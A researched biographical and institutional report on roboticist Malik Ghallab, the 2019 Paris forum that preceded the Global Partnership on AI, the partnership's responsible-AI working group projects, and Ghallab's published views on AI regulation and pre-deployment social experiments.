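# Malik Ghallab and the Global Partnership on AI's work on responsible AI

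## The 2019 Paris forum and the founding of the Global Partnership on AI

Malik Ghallab is a French researcher in robotics and artificial intelligence. His documented link to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body of governments and independent experts, is a scientific forum he co-organised in Paris in October 2019, eight months before GPAI's launch. GPAI's Responsible AI Working Group brought together experts on the responsible development, use and governance of AI. Ghallab's name does not appear in the group's lists for 2020 to 2023 or on a later archived web page of the group, though he could still have helped in ways that were not recorded.

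Ghallab made his career studying how robots can decide what to do, a technical problem with little direct connection to international governance. His main field, automated planning, is the design of programs that work out a course of action from a description of the present situation, the actions available and the goal. He worked on representing action and time, and on planning and learning algorithms for robots, according to a short biography from the Grenoble computing laboratory LIG. Much of this work went into IxTeT, a system that plans with explicit time constraints and can also recognise "chronicles", characteristic patterns of events over time. IxTeT has been used in robotics, scheduling and process supervision, according to the author note on uculture.fr's page for *Automated Planning*, a textbook Ghallab wrote with Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso.

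Ghallab was also a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and headed both the national robotics programme Robea and LAAS-CNRS, a large laboratory in Toulouse. He took part in the general management of Inria, the national institute for computer science, so he had held senior posts at both of the institutes that later organised the Paris forum. He is still active. LAAS-CNRS's *Malik Ghallab* page lists a 2025 book on acting, planning and learning, and a February 2026 seminar on the alignment problem, the question of how to guarantee that a machine's behaviour fits human goals and values.

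### From a G7 proposal to a partnership

GPAI began as a Franco-Canadian idea. On 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit in Canada, Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau issued a joint declaration on AI and announced an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence". Canada and France published the panel's mandate that December at a G7 conference on AI, according to *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the launch release published by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore.

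*Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, a one-page fact sheet from this period by the French economy ministry's Direction générale des Entreprises, outlines a draft structure for the panel. Participating countries would meet once a year at a high level to give strategic direction. A steering committee of states, companies, scientists and civil society would oversee the work, a secretariat would handle administration, and a yearly plenary of experts would produce a report. The suggested subjects included data and privacy, trust in AI, the future of work, and human rights.

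France held the G7 presidency in 2019 and used it to widen support for the plan. Braunschweig and Ghallab (2021) gave their own short history of these talks in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity*, the book that followed the forum. When the G7's digital ministers met in May, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union came out in favour. At the Biarritz summit of 24–26 August, the plan took the name Global Partnership on AI and, according to Braunschweig and Ghallab, won the backing of the G7 states, four invited countries (India, Chile, South Africa and Australia) and New Zealand.

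Biarritz was less decisive than that account suggests. According to the launch release, the leaders there only acknowledged the Franco-Canadian proposal. The United States still opposed joining and dropped its opposition only in May 2020, Science|Business reported the following month. American officials had feared that the group would set rigid standards and slow AI down, but by 2020 they were more worried about a world shaped by China's view of the technology. Chile and South Africa were not among the founding members. So when Ghallab and his colleagues opened their forum in October 2019, the partnership had a name and considerable political support, but no agreed membership or rules.

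### The Global Forum on AI for Humanity

The forum met in Paris on 28–30 October 2019. In *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, an interview published that month in CNRS Le Journal, Ghallab explained that Macron had announced the forum a year earlier and that it was meant in particular to inform the work of a future organisation for international cooperation on AI. He added that holding it in Paris expressed France's wish for a position in the field, in research and economic development as well as in responsible AI. The CNRS and Inria assembled an international programme committee of 35 people, co-chaired by Ghallab and Bertrand Braunschweig, then director of Inria's Saclay centre. Its members included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University.

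Ghallab expected nearly 450 participants from 24 countries and nearly 150 speakers, most of them academics, with some from industry, civil society and government. Afterwards, Programme National de Recherche en IA (2019), the newsletter of the French national AI research programme, reported some 400 participants and more than 150 speakers across five workshops and eight plenary sessions.

In the interview he described two themes. The first was using AI to address large human problems, above all the UN's Sustainable Development Goals on health, poverty, access to education and the environment. The second was better assessing AI's risks and the ways to contain them. His examples were mostly economic and social: automation changes how societies divide up work; platforms, high-frequency trading and automatic pricing change how markets run; and tools that help people make decisions can, in his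 word, "alienate" them. He wanted research and experiments on all of these, and hoped that specialists from many fields could reach a consensus on responsible development.

The programme gave the second theme more room. ActuIA's *Le Global Forum on AI for Humanity se tient cette semaine*, a preview in the French AI press, set out seven thematic sessions for the last two days:

- trustworthy AI, including security, privacy and intelligibility (chairs: Raja Chatila and Virginia Dignum)
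- data governance (Sylvie Delacroix and Joëlle Pineau)
- the future of work and AI's economic effects (Yuko Harayama and Michela Milano)
- the delegation of decisions to machines, and human oversight (Rebecca Finlay and Hideaki Takeda)
- human values, bias and fairness (Françoise Soulié-Fogelman)
- the next technical challenges in core AI (Junichi Tsujii)
- AI and global challenges (Jocelyn Maclure and Stuart Russell)

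Only the last session was mainly about applying AI to the world's problems, and even there the organisers made the benefits conditional on everything the earlier sessions had covered: reliability, oversight, sound data governance and the removal of bias. The opening session called for techniques and rules to validate, certify and audit AI tools. Ghallab helped design the programme but is not listed among the session chairs.

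Ghallab called the forum a launch pad for GPAI and said its recommendations were meant to serve as the first agenda of the partnership's working groups. The forum's own description, written beforehand and available on KDD Lab's *Global Forum on AI for Humanity* page, similarly calls it the "formal launch pad for GPAI" and a source for the working groups' future agenda. In September 2019, Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy, told a parliamentary office that the meeting was both a diplomatic initiative and a gathering of scientists that should feed a programme of work for 2020 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès*, 2019).

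These are statements of intent by the people responsible for the event. The language afterwards was more modest. According to the French launch release of June 2020, also carried by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, the experts at the forum had "discussed about possible priority topics for GPAI", which is less than setting an agenda. Macron (2020), in *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, his speech to the partnership's first summit that December, thanked the experts who "immediately set to work, after meeting in Paris in October 2019". This supports some continuity between the Paris meeting and the working groups, but he named none of the experts, so the speech is no evidence about Ghallab in particular.

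### Members, committees and experts

Fifteen founding members launched GPAI on 15 June 2020: the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they committed to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied work, in line with the AI principles of the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

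GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes an organisation with several layers. A council of ministers or deputy ministers from every member set the strategic direction and had the final say. A steering committee of five government and six non-government representatives turned that direction into work plans. Below it, the Multistakeholder Experts Group brought together 100 to 150 specialists, who met in plenary at least once a year and were divided into four working groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The Responsible AI Working Group also had a subgroup on the pandemic.

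Two centres of expertise supported the experts. CEIMIA, in Montreal, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and a Paris centre run by Inria supported those on work and commerce. A secretariat at the OECD served the council and the steering committee. The group closest to Ghallab's writing on responsible AI therefore got its support from Montreal rather than from Inria, where he had once been a manager.

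Member governments could nominate experts, and experts could also nominate themselves with a curriculum vitae and a statement of interest. The two centres ran a competition for self-nominated candidates, the steering committee chose among them, and the council approved the selection. GPAI had no self-nominated experts until 2021, when it took 15. All experts served for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their country or employer, and gave about six to eight unpaid hours a month. The revised rules in GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) let each member nominate up to three people and capped the number of experts at six times the number of members.

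A working group's co-chairs could also invite observers to fill gaps in expertise or to contribute to particular projects and reports. In 2021, an observer might therefore work on a GPAI report without being one of GPAI's member experts. Under the narrower 2022 rules, observers could attend and, if the chair agreed, speak, but they took no part in decisions. A separate category of "external experts" covered people whom a group brought in for their knowledge. As a result, "observer" can mean different things in lists from different years.

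These rules reserved no place for the organisers of the Paris forum, so Ghallab would have needed a government nomination, a successful application, or an invitation.

### The partnership Ghallab expected

In the October 2019 interview, Ghallab also outlined how GPAI would probably work, but stressed that the G7 countries and their partners were still negotiating the details. His outline can be compared with the earlier Franco-Canadian draft and with GPAI as it existed two years later.

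| | Franco-Canadian draft | Ghallab, October 2019 | GPAI, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political direction | Yearly high-level meeting | Council of country representatives | Council of ministers or deputy ministers |
| Steering committee | States, industry, scientists, civil society | Experts and state representatives | Five government and six non-government members |
| Secretariat | Yes, no host given | Permanent, relying on a body such as the OECD | At the OECD in Paris |
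| Working groups | Three examples: governance, innovation, development | Yes, subjects not given | Four |
| Experts' plenary | Yearly | Yearly, from 2020 | Yearly, from December 2020 |
| Centres of expertise | None | None | Montreal and Paris |

Ghallab was right on almost every point. His one large omission was the pair of centres, which Macron announced at the forum along with the OECD secretariat. Ghallab also expected the plenary to take over from the forum in 2020, and it did, although the pandemic forced the meeting online. The plenary was only a loose successor, since it was a meeting of GPAI's own experts and the forum had been a scientific conference with hundreds of guests.

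The accuracy of the sketch suggests that Ghallab was well informed about the negotiations in the autumn of 2019, more than that he had foresight. Most of the design was already in the Franco-Canadian draft, and a meeting of GPAI's future members was due to take place during the forum. The sketch does not show that he shaped the result, and he claimed no part in the design.

### An IPCC for AI?

The interviewer asked Ghallab whether GPAI would work like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research for governments. He answered that the IPCC had inspired GPAI but that GPAI should operate differently. Pailhès had been less careful a month earlier, when he told parliamentarians that Biarritz had produced an agreement to create the IPCC of artificial intelligence.

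GPAI's founding language reflects the IPCC's influence. The partnership undertook to weigh the technical, social and economic evidence about AI's effects "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis" and to look at options for "adaptation and mitigation". Both phrases echo the IPCC's statement of its own role on climate change.

Ghallab's qualification held in practice. The IPCC reviews published research rather than doing its own, and governments approve its summaries line by line, which is a large part of why those summaries carry weight in negotiations. GPAI ran applied projects that could produce tools and datasets as well as reports. Its 2022 rules steered it away from developing high-level norms or policy and excluded national defence altogether. Its membership was also much narrower, because applicants had to endorse a set of democratic values and win a vote of the existing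 members. Such a body can get practical work done among like-minded countries, but it is badly placed to settle what the whole world accepts as the state of the evidence, which is what people usually mean when they ask for an IPCC for AI.

In 2024 GPAI stopped operating as a separate organisation but kept its name. On 26 June its executive council approved a plan for an "integrated partnership" with the OECD, set out in a concept note for GPAI's ministers (GPAI, 2024). The two organisations announced the change at a summit in New Delhi on 3–4 July. Membership grew from 29 (Digital Watch, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*) to 44 countries on six continents (OECD, 2024).

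The founders had put the secretariat at the OECD but insisted that the experts' work be strictly independent, and until the merger GPAI's publications had to carry a notice that GPAI was a separate entity. Now the OECD secretariat supports a council, a plenary and a steering group within a single structure. The old expert group's archive, on the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* page, carries a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve these reports because the experts had planned them before the integration. This seems to imply that members do approve reports under the new arrangement. If so, GPAI has become a little more like the IPCC in requiring government approval, though less like it in the independence that GPAI's founders advertised.

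The closest equivalent to an IPCC for AI is now the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly approved terms of reference for the panel and for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The panel has 40 experts from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. It published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the report went to the opening session of the dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July (UN News, 2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) noted that all 193 UN member states were party to that session. The panel assesses evidence but sets no rules, a role The Next Web (2026) described as scientific rather than regulatory. It is to report annually, and the next dialogue is scheduled for New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

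The International AI Safety Report also resembles the IPCC in its method. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 independent experts wrote the 2026 edition, a 220-page review with 1,451 references, and nominees from over 30 countries, the EU and the OECD sat on its advisory panel. The report has a narrower subject, covering the risks of general-purpose AI and leaving out most of the benefits. The UN panel has a wider remit and political audience, but its members are 40 individuals, whereas the IPCC's members are governments.

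## What the partnership's records show about his role

GPAI's working groups named their experts in their reports for the partnership's annual summits. Malik Ghallab's name is not in any of the lists below, which cover every group in 2020, three of the four main groups in 2021, and only the Responsible AI Working Group after that.

| List | Experts | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI, 2020 | 30 | 7 |
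| Responsible AI, 2021 | 35 | 11 |
| Responsible AI, 2022 | 64 | 12 |
| Responsible AI, 2023 | 43 | 2 |
| Responsible AI, later web page | 48 | 3 |
| Pandemic response subgroup, 2020 | 21 | 2 |
| Data governance, 2020 | 27 | 2 |
| Data governance, 2021 | 34 | 5 |
| Future of work, 2020 | 25 | 1 |
| Future of work, 2021 | 34 | 1 |
| Innovation and commercialisation, 2020 | 29 | 9 |

The numbers count the names on each list, which do not always match the totals in the same report.

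The Responsible AI Working Group's first 30 members were nominated by GPAI's founding members or recommended by UNESCO, according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). Fourteen came from technical fields and 16 from the social sciences, the humanities and related professions. The group welcomed its first self-nominated experts in early 2022, when it also absorbed the pandemic subgroup, according to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022). Ghallab could have applied by then, but there is no evidence of whether he did.

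Ghallab is not listed in the 2021 or 2022 annex on individual projects. These annexes are a more promising place to look for him because they also list outside specialists. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) lists 20 invited specialists for its climate committee and 14 for its social media committee, including weather forecasters, British civil servants and two lawyers from New Zealand. The 2022 annex covers four projects.

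CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supported the group, appears in these reports mainly as a funder and coordinator. It provided seed money for projects, according to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2021), and in the summer of 2022 its coordinator met the responsible AI experts individually. Lama Saouma of CEIMIA was an invited specialist on the social media project that year. Sophie Fallaha, the centre's executive director, moderated the group's session at a GPAI summit, according to IndiaAI's *Leveraging AI Potential By Ensuring Adoption of Responsible AI*. None of these documents mentions Ghallab holding a role at CEIMIA, but they are not lists of its staff or board.

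### The French experts

Raja Chatila, a roboticist who directed a human-machine interaction laboratory at Sorbonne University, was the leading French figure in the group. He was co-chair from 2020 to 2023, first with Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Montreal AI institute Mila, and by 2022 with Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal. Chatila also sat on the committee that supervised the group's first study, co-led its climate project and was a member of its social media committee. The participant list on GPAI's old website, which stopped updating after the merger with the OECD, shows Amir Banifatemi and Francesca Rossi as co-chairs and no longer includes him.

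Chatila also co-chaired the session on trustworthy AI at the 2019 Paris forum. Anyone who remembers that a French roboticist from the forum later led GPAI's work on responsible AI is probably thinking of him.

The other French member in the first two years was David Sadek of the defence and electronics company Thales. Gaël Varoquaux of Inria joined in 2022. He had served on the pandemic subgroup, whose members are listed in GPAI's *Ai & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020).

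France's experts in the other groups came from institutions close to Ghallab's own. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020) lists Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at a CNRS laboratory, and Yann Ferguson, a sociologist based in Toulouse. The *Innovation & Commercialization Working Groupe Report* (2020) lists Françoise Soulié-Fogelman as co-chair and Fawzi Nashashibi, who ran Inria's transport robotics team, as a member. The *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) lists Bertrand Monthubert of the regional data organisation Occitanie Data and Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, a policy organisation.

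Each GPAI member nominated only one or two experts to the future of work group, according to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021), and the French names in the other groups suggest a similar limit. Two roboticists, a CNRS laboratory, Inria and Toulouse were already represented, so Ghallab's absence needs no special explanation. The reports do not show whether France ever considered him.

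### Where the group's agenda came from

Ghallab presented the forum's recommendations as a first agenda for GPAI's working groups, but the Responsible AI Working Group's account of its first six months gives a different origin for its agenda.

The members held their first meeting on 31 July 2020. On 25 August they decided to commission a review of existing efforts on responsible AI, to find gaps and avoid repeating other people's work. Nine bidders responded to a public call. On 28 September a committee of nine members, including Chatila, chose The Future Society, where Miailhe worked while also serving as a GPAI expert on data governance. The review identified 30 promising initiatives and judged them on criteria such as effectiveness, fit with the OECD's AI principles and potential to grow across countries and sectors. It made nine recommendations in four areas.

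One of its main pieces of advice was to set up committees on pressing issues, and the group created five:

- drug discovery and open science
- climate change
- education
- the governance and transparency of social media
- the means of governing AI, including certification and audit

The review was only one source of these committees. The co-chairs had already raised the idea on 5 October, a week after they hired The Future Society and three weeks before they saw a draft. In November they asked members which of the five they would like to join, and GPAI explained the final choice partly by what members were "interested in" and "willing to explore". So the agenda came from both a consultant's survey of the field and what the volunteers wanted to work on. Governments also influenced it. The pandemic subgroup existed because a GPAI task force had asked for it, and in 2021 the group settled on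 its projects after discussions with the partnership's steering committee and council.

The 2020 report does not mention the Paris forum. The fifth committee's work comes closest to what was discussed there, since the forum's opening session had also called for ways to certify and audit AI tools. But many people in the field were asking for that in 2019, and the subject did not become one of the group's two main projects in 2021. The forum had no separate sessions on education or drug discovery. It did have sessions on data governance and the future of work, and both became GPAI working groups, but the French economy ministry had already suggested data and the future of work in its early sketch of the partnership.

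The forum's influence is easier to see in the choice of people. Seven of the 12 session chairs announced for Paris appear in GPAI's lists a year later. Chatila, Soulié-Fogelman and Yuko Harayama each became co-chair of a working group. Virginia Dignum, Michela Milano and Junichi Tsujii became members, and Stuart Russell became an observer. Harayama and Milano, who had chaired the forum's session on work, both joined the future of work group.

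Governments may have picked people who had impressed them in Paris. It is just as possible that they and the forum's organisers drew on the same small circle of senior researchers, in which case the forum made little difference. Neither Ghallab nor Bertrand Braunschweig, who together chaired the forum's programme committee, appears on any of the 2020 lists.

### The climate roadmap

The group's first large publication was a set of recommendations to governments on AI and climate change, released for the Paris summit of November 2021. Chatila and Miailhe led the committee. David Rolnick, Priya Donti, Lynn Kaack and Peter Clutton-Brock, from Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI and Climate, worked with the committee on the recommendations.

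Part of the roadmap covers how to move useful AI tools from research into wider use. AI can forecast solar power, run heating and cooling more efficiently and spot deforestation in satellite images, but GPAI says many of these applications stall at the research stage or fail to spread after a first trial. The roadmap therefore recommends that governments provide shared data and test sites, fund research based on its likely effect on the climate, and adjust market rules in heavily regulated sectors such as energy and farming.

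The roadmap also describes three ways AI can add to emissions. Some applications raise emissions directly. Others do so by changing how a whole system behaves. If AI makes driving easier, for example, people may drive more. The third is through the energy and hardware that AI itself needs. The experts wanted governments to consider all three when they regulate, fund or buy AI, which goes further than the usual call for efficient data centres. They also wanted governments to collect data on AI's emissions and train people to judge such projects.

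A year later the project had moved on to measurement. A joint report with the OECD proposed indicators for the environmental effects of AI computing and identified the difficulty of separating AI computing from computing in general as a basic obstacle. The group also wrote a self-assessment for electricity companies and a draft report on biodiversity. The draft warned that AI would not solve the loss of species and was worth using only where its benefits outweighed its risks and environmental harm. GPAI reported that several member countries were keen to support further work, but it did not name a government that had adopted the roadmap.

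### Experiments inside social media companies

The other main project of 2021 was about recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in each user's social media feed. Its leaders were Alistair Knott and Kate Hannah, both at New Zealand universities, and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa. They wanted to know whether these systems steer people towards harmful content.

The worry comes from a feedback loop. A recommender learns what a person likes from their clicks, but people can only click on what the system has shown them, so it learns partly from the results of its own earlier recommendations. Theoretical models show that small nudges can add up until a feed has drifted far from where it started, but they don't show how often this happens on real platforms.

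Researchers outside the companies had done most of the earlier studies, using public data, experiments on users and interfaces, or the limited access that platforms give to outside software. Some found significant harm, while others found small effects or none. According to GPAI, an important reason for the disagreement was that none of these methods properly tested cause and effect.

A researcher may find that people who watch many extremist videos also receive many extremist recommendations. The recommender may have led them to these videos, or they may have sought the videos out and the recommender adjusted to their choices. To tell which happened, the researcher would have to know what similar people would have watched under a different recommender, and only the company can change the recommender.

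Companies already run experiments in which they give different versions of a system to different groups of users and compare how the groups behave, mostly to find out which version keeps people engaged. If the groups start out alike, a later difference between them is an effect of the version they received. The GPAI experts proposed that governments ask companies to use the same trials to measure how users relate to harmful content. They suggested starting with terrorist and violent extremist material, because companies already shared a database of it and governments were already working with them on the subject. The public would learn how the algorithm affects people, and the company could keep its code and its users' personal data private.

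The experts said the exercise would not affect anyone's experience of the platform, because it would use trials that companies were running anyway. This makes the proposal easier for a company to accept, but it limits what a government could learn. If a company never tests a version with much weaker personalisation, its trials cannot show what such a version would do.

Putting the idea into practice was slow. In 2021 the New Zealand government invited one company to take part. The following year the governments of New Zealand and the United States announced a pilot with Twitter and Microsoft, using privacy technology from OpenMined. In its 2022 report the group still listed a collaboration with a social media company as a goal for 2023. Companies had sent lawyers and policy staff to the discussions, so Knott and his colleagues asked to talk to the engineers who ran the systems.

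The project's later publications, in the OECD's archive, include a pilot on classifying political hate speech in India and a brief on how the EU's Digital Services Act could open platforms to public research. According to the same archive, the project's 2023 work influenced the EU AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, but the archive does not list which provisions it affected.

### What the lists leave out

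GPAI's lists are good evidence of who held a formal position but incomplete records of who did the work. Olivia Erdelyi, a lecturer in New Zealand, belonged to the team that compiled the future of work group's first catalogue of AI in workplaces. Her name is in the report's description of that team but not in the list of contributors at the front. The 2022 responsible AI report gives a total of 11 observers but lists 12.

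Many other people contributed who would not be expected to appear on a membership list. The climate roadmap drew on consultations with a "broad set of stakeholders", but the working group's report identifies few of them. The data governance group invited guests to its workshops in 2020, and a year later it planned 120 interviews for one project on data justice. Inria led the 2021 summit in Paris, and ActuIA (2021) reported that the public could follow sessions online. A membership list does not show who spoke or joined a discussion at such an event.

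Ghallab could also have read a draft for Chatila or advised one of the French experts in conversation, and none of these lists would show it. There is no evidence that he did either.

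## Ghallab's published views on responsible AI and its governance

Ghallab's opinions are much better documented than any contact he had with GPAI's experts. He set them out most fully in *Responsible AI: Requirements and Challenges*, a position paper that LAAS-CNRS lists among his journal articles for 2019, the year of the Paris forum. In it, he asked how to steer research towards socially useful AI and how to limit the risks. He mentioned GPAI only once, as an international panel that the G7 had recently announced.

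### Why useful research goes undone

The paper begins by arguing that investors look for high, quick returns, so they tend to neglect projects that mainly benefit society, especially in the early stages, when the risk of failure is greatest. Ghallab took his examples from work on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as reading satellite images to help farmers, sharing medical data on epidemics and simulating cities. Foundations pay for a few such projects. Governments have AI plans, but he thought their budgets were modest compared with the research spending of a few large companies, and he wanted more public money concentrated on key goals.

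Money alone would not be enough, because universities also discourage this work. Many of these projects need what Ghallab calls integrative research, which tackles a real problem by combining several AI methods or by working with other fields and the people affected. A crop-monitoring system, for example, might have to learn patterns from images, reason with what agronomists already know and explain its advice to a farmer. Different research communities work on these tasks, often with incompatible mathematics. Combining their methods takes years of collaboration and field tests, and the system is ultimately judged by whether it works on the farm. A researcher whose career depends on publication counts therefore has good reason to pick a narrower problem.

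Ghallab also blamed the attitude, held by many scientists, that their job is to produce knowledge and society's job is to decide what to do with it. He thought AI moved too fast, and was too closely tied to its applications, for that division to hold. He gave no figures on how much useful research goes undone for these reasons. His argument rests mostly on his experience, which included running a large laboratory and a national research programme.

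### Risks to life, to users and to society

Ghallab sorted the risks into three groups: the safety of critical systems, the security and privacy of individual users, and harm to society.

Ghallab also wrote about safety, his own field. Engineers use verification and validation to check that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. These methods work well in closed settings that engineers can model accurately, but a robot in a busy street or a program that keeps learning is much harder to check. Ghallab listed several open problems: how to measure the uncertainty of a medical diagnosis, how to infer the safety of a whole system from that of its parts when some are black boxes, and how a system can monitor whether the assumptions it depends on still hold and adapt when they don't. He expected companies to deploy many systems before anyone solved these problems, so he wanted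 designers and users to at least know about them.

Ghallab saw security and privacy as a different kind of problem, because many of the techniques already existed but companies were not using them. He attributed this to weak economic incentives and weak regulation. European data protection law had only partly helped. People may have some control over their own data, but they have little over the models that companies build from everyone's combined data. He suggested further work on data trusts, which would act as intermediaries between users and platforms and make the relationship less one-sided.

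His third group depends on a distinction between individual adoption and social acceptability. Millions of people may buy a product that harms society in the long term by damaging social cohesion, human rights or the environment. For example, each shopper sees only a price and decides whether to pay it, but pricing programs that learn from one another's prices can end up charging more, as a cartel would, without any explicit agreement between the sellers.

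He was also worried about jobs. He cited an OECD study of 21 countries in which 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation and another 20 to 25% at medium risk. He argued that unemployment benefits are designed for temporary downturns and would be inadequate for a lasting change.

### Laws before ethics codes

Ghallab considered ethics guidelines and company pledges useful but insufficient, and thought regulation and public policy more urgent because of companies' commercial incentives. A few very large corporations offer services that people regard as essential, and users have little power to negotiate the terms. He wrote that it is natural for these corporations to harvest profitable data about behaviour for as long as the law allows. An ethics code does not remove that incentive. He also expected companies to keep using manipulative techniques until someone regulated them.

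There were many codes of AI principles. In their introduction to the 2021 book that followed the forum, Braunschweig and Ghallab cited one comparison of 74 documents and another of 36, most of which covered the same eight themes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates the era of "AI Principles" to roughly 2015–20 and describes today's policy debates as mainly political, legal and technical, though still often reliant on ethical judgements. Ghallab's ranking is compatible with this, since someone has to decide which harms a law should prevent.

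He was more sceptical about building ethics into the machines themselves. Engineers can define properties such as security, privacy and freedom from bias well enough to design for them. But he did not see how anyone would write a specification for an automated weapon or trader that resolves moral dilemmas on principle, and without a specification, engineers cannot verify the machine. He also thought the phrase "artificial moral agent" could mislead people about what machines can do.

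Relying on law is a problem because law is slow. Ghallab estimated that a society needs decades to understand a problem, educate people about it and build political support for regulation. Technology changes much faster, and no one has models that reliably predict the social effects of a new product, so lawmakers cannot simply act in advance.

This is the paper's central claim, but he offered no case histories to support his estimate of decades. The EU approved its AI Act within five years of the paper, so a legislature can move faster than he suggested. However, his estimate includes the years of public argument before anyone drafts a law, and it may be more realistic for subjects on which governments disagree.

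### Experiments before deployment

As a remedy, Ghallab proposed social experiments before a technology comes into wide use. AI researchers and social scientists would work on them together, adding modelling and simulation to the observation that social scientists usually rely on. He did not describe such an experiment in detail. For example, a few employment offices might use a program that ranks job seekers while similar offices carry on as before. After a year, researchers would compare who had found work and check whether staff had stopped using their own judgement.

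In his October 2019 interview with CNRS Le Journal, he presented these experiments as part of a wider programme of technical and social research, education, public debate and observation of AI's effects. He also wanted governments to look for ways to regulate and, where necessary, to apply the precautionary principle without hesitation, as they already do with other technologies. This principle allows governments to act against a serious possible harm before scientists are certain of it.

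The most familiar objection is that precaution also harms people. If an automated car would prevent deaths, for example, people die while regulators wait for proof that it is safe. Ghallab could answer that he asked for precaution only where necessary and that nobody yet knew how many lives such systems would save. In the 2019 paper he called the hoped-for reductions in road accidents and medical errors hard to quantify, and a trial is one way to measure them. But he didn't say how likely or how serious a harm must be before the principle applies, so people who disagree about a technology will also disagree about whether precaution is necessary.

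Small trials can also miss large effects. Pricing programs may do little harm until most sellers in a market use them, so a trial with three shops would find nothing. Ghallab recommended simulation, which could help, but a simulation needs a reasonable model of how people and companies behave, and he admitted that predictive models were not available. GPAI's later social media project avoided part of the problem by proposing to use companies' own trials on live platforms, though by then the systems were already in wide use.

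General-purpose systems such as chatbots are also awkward to test because they have no single use to try out, and the company may replace the model before a year-long trial ends. The best solution is probably to test particular uses, such as tutoring in schools, and repeat the test when the software changes substantially, though that would be expensive.

Someone would also have to make companies wait. Voluntary trials have the same weakness that Ghallab saw in voluntary ethics codes, and compulsory trials need a law, which he himself said could take decades. The remedy therefore seems to depend on the slow process it was supposed to make up for. A country that passed such a law alone might also lose business to countries that didn't. Public bodies such as schools, hospitals and welfare offices could partly solve the problem by demanding trial results before they buy software, often without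 new legislation. This would not cover consumer platforms, where many of the harms he described arise.

Ghallab has a good answer available for people who dislike the idea of experimenting on the public at all: releasing an untested system to millions of people is also an experiment, and it has no comparison group.

### The 2021 book and its hopes for GPAI

Springer published *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* in 2021, with chapters by organisers and moderators of the forum. In the preface, Braunschweig and Ghallab compared AI to writing and printing, which also changed law, the economy and religion, but more slowly. They saw economic competition and politics as the two forces behind AI's development. They considered competition powerful but mostly short-sighted, and said politics had to wait for public understanding to catch up.

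The introduction cites a survey of 2,360 large companies, in which 58% had adopted AI in at least one function or business unit, but only 13% of the adopters were taking steps to reduce the risks. The two editors argued that academic researchers also lack incentives to assess risk, and that studies of new techniques therefore far outnumber studies of their dangers.

The editors hoped the book would support GPAI's work. They expected the partnership to be driven mostly by science, to work through technical projects and to run experiments to support its recommendations. This is close to what Ghallab had asked for in 2019. They also matched the book's chapters to GPAI's working groups, with five chapters for responsible AI and direct counterparts for data governance and the future of work. This matching shows which chapters the editors thought relevant, but not whether the groups used them.

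Other contributors also wrote about international governance. Lyse Langlois and Catherine Régis considered whether GPAI, the UN or UNESCO should lead efforts towards globally accepted ethics charters. Pekka Ala-Pietilä and Nathalie Smuha proposed a framework for global cooperation that would balance the need to act quickly with the need to consider the whole problem and local circumstances.

Régis, Chatila and Banifatemi, three of the five known co-chairs of GPAI's Responsible AI Working Group, wrote for the book. Chatila led the chapter on trustworthy AI, and Banifatemi co-wrote one on sharing AI tools for social good. This overlap of people is the closest connection between Ghallab's published work and the group. The editors described GPAI's plans in their introduction but did not mention a role in it for either editor.

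GPAI's like-minded members may find it easier to agree on data protection or fair hiring software. But addressing some of the dangers on Ghallab's 2019 list, especially autonomous weapons, requires agreement with countries outside the partnership.

### Language models and human values

Ghallab has continued to write and speak about AI's place in society. In May 2024 he gave a talk on its potential and limits in education to a meeting of education councils in Rabat. His slides, *AI Principles* (Ghallab, 2024), divide AI's successes into specialised tasks before 2010, interpreting data after that, and generating data after 2020. The same year, he and Jessica Eynard wrote the introduction and conclusion to a volume of colloquium papers on AI, according to Université Toulouse Capitole. His biography on the website for Ghallab and Nau's book *Automated Planning and Acting* mentions "initiatives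 regarding socially responsible research in AI" but does not name any.

Ghallab's fullest recent statement is *GPT et les grands modèles du langage en Intelligence Artificielle*, a 2024 report on language models that grew out of a November 2023 lecture to a learned academy in Toulouse. It compares these models with older systems that reason from formal knowledge. Language models are versatile and easy to talk to, but opaque and unreliable. The older systems are narrow and laborious to build, but they can explain their conclusions, and engineers can prove that they reason correctly from the knowledge they were given. Ghallab wanted researchers to combine the two, the kind of integrative research he had called for in 2019. The contrast has blurred since then, as language models can now write long proofs that software can check.

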